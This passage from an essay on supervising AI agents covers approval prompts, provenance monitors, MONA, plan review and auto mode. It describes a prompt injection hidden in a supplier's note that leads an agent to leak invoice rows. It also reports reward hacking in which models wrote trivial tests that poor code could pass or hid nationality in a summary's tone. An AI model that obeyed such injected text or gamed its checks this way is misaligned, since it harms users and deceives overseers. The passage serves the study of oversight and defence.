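The harm can also build up across several agents. In the supplier example, the purchasing department's agent might store the copy, and the accounts department's agent might use it as a reference while running every night with write access. Each department's reviewer would have approved something reasonable, but neither would have seen both steps. Altman and Lee's ambitious army officers pose a similar problem for a defender. The manager would learn more by listing what all the permissions now allow in combination than by asking whether any one agent is trustworthy.

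### Showing the reviewer the total

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see such a total. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report.

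Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. They used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
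| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the details, the restrictions and the history at all. With only 20 people using each prompt, the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. The combined statement made no difference for violations that depended on a link running through several steps, which are the cases most like the supplier example. Reviewers approved 7 out of 30 such violations with either prompt.

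The fullest prompt took 17 seconds longer than the shortest one, which adds up to almost an hour a day for someone who faces 200 requests. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. If they make up one in 1,000, and the fullest prompt stops about 31 more out of every 100 of them, it saves time overall only if a harmful action would take more than about 15 hours to put right. When less is at stake, it is reasonable for a busy person to click through the prompts. The calculation also overstates the benefit of careful review, because it leaves out the additional harmless requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

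A program can track the cumulative effect of an agent's actions without getting tired. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file and checks every proposed action against the user's restrictions. In 120 runs with malicious content, blocking the actions it flagged reduced the number of runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. Without its memory of earlier events, the monitor caught only 20 per cent of the cumulative violations in a separate test, down from 86 per cent.

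The monitor needs complete records. When it had access to only part of an agent's activity and blocked whatever it could not assess, the agent finished just 77 per cent of its harmless tasks. The supplier example would be hard to monitor because the stored copy, the schedule and the supplier list might belong to three different products.

People could instead set limits in advance, but those limits must settle whether an action is allowed. Another group in Yan's study wrote four standing rules, covering spending, sending, deleting and private information, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action nobody had requested, they approved it two thirds of the time. They blocked only about 40 per cent of these actions, while people without rules blocked 60 per cent. An "ask" rule is like a red line drawn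 by a government that hasn't decided what to do if someone crosses it. A rule against unattended programs changing payment details would have stopped the supplier series at the fourth request, though someone would then have to enter the corrections each morning.

### Asking what a preparatory step is for

Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a related problem in training. A model trained with rewards for good results may find ways to earn them that its developers would not want, which is known as reward hacking. In multi-step reward hacking, no single step is enough to do this. Ordinary training encourages it by crediting an early step with the rewards it helps later steps earn, even if no human understands what the early step was for.

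*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model gets credit. Each step receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, regardless of later success. The model therefore has no incentive to prepare for something that the overseer cannot foresee or would not approve.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for software and then the software itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. With the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones. In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on each using only the summary. Ordinary training taught it to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the new method did not. The cheating returned when the researchers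 replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task.

The method changes what a model learns, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems. A reviewer can still apply the same principle by approving a preparatory step only for a use she can foresee and granting only the access that use requires. For example, the manager could ask why the agent needs its own copy of the supplier list. The agent would use the copy to find unpaid invoices faster, which requires names and invoice numbers but no bank details. A copy without bank details could not have led the agent to restore the wrong account number.

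Asking for approval of each action takes time, and it rules out steps that are useful for reasons the reviewer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder until the game was over. The agent's explanation may also be persuasive but wrong. Letting a model argue for its action before the overseer scores it can make cheating within a single step more likely.

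### Approving plans, and letting permissions expire

Reviewing a whole plan makes it easier to see where the steps lead. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, but only 3 per cent of its requests to approve individual actions. Part of the difference must be taste, since people may want a different design for reasons unrelated to safety. But users also seem to engage more with a plan than with a command.

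The engineer Eric Drexler proposes an "open agency" model that would make this separation routine. Some AI systems would suggest plans, others would help people evaluate them, and others would carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets and deadlines. His outline doesn't discuss what those systems would remember between tasks. If the deadlines also applied to stored data and permissions, the agent's copy of the supplier list and its nightly job would disappear when the task that justified them ended. The agent would then have to reread the files and ask for access again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

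A few well-placed checks can save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents that sometimes made mistakes. Checks at calculated points cut total time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, because people caught errors before the agent had built on them. The researchers chose those points to save time, so other points might be better for noticing that permissions are accumulating.

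### Saving attention for what cannot be undone

Anthropic's automatic alternative, auto mode, uses a second program to review each action and block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In the experiment where human testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89 per cent. *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with it. Business customers who use the mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though teams that chose it may already have been more productive.

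This concentrates caution where v is about to fall, which is where a defender would want it, but it is less suited to a slow accumulation of access. The manager can reverse all four permissions in the supplier example, and correcting a digit in a list is an ordinary edit. A filter for irreversible actions might let all of these through and react only when the agent is about to send a payment. If the firm's own payment software sends the money, the agent never takes an irreversible action. The manager would have to treat the request for write access as the dangerous one, because the payments that depend on it are hard to recover even though the permission is easy to withdraw.
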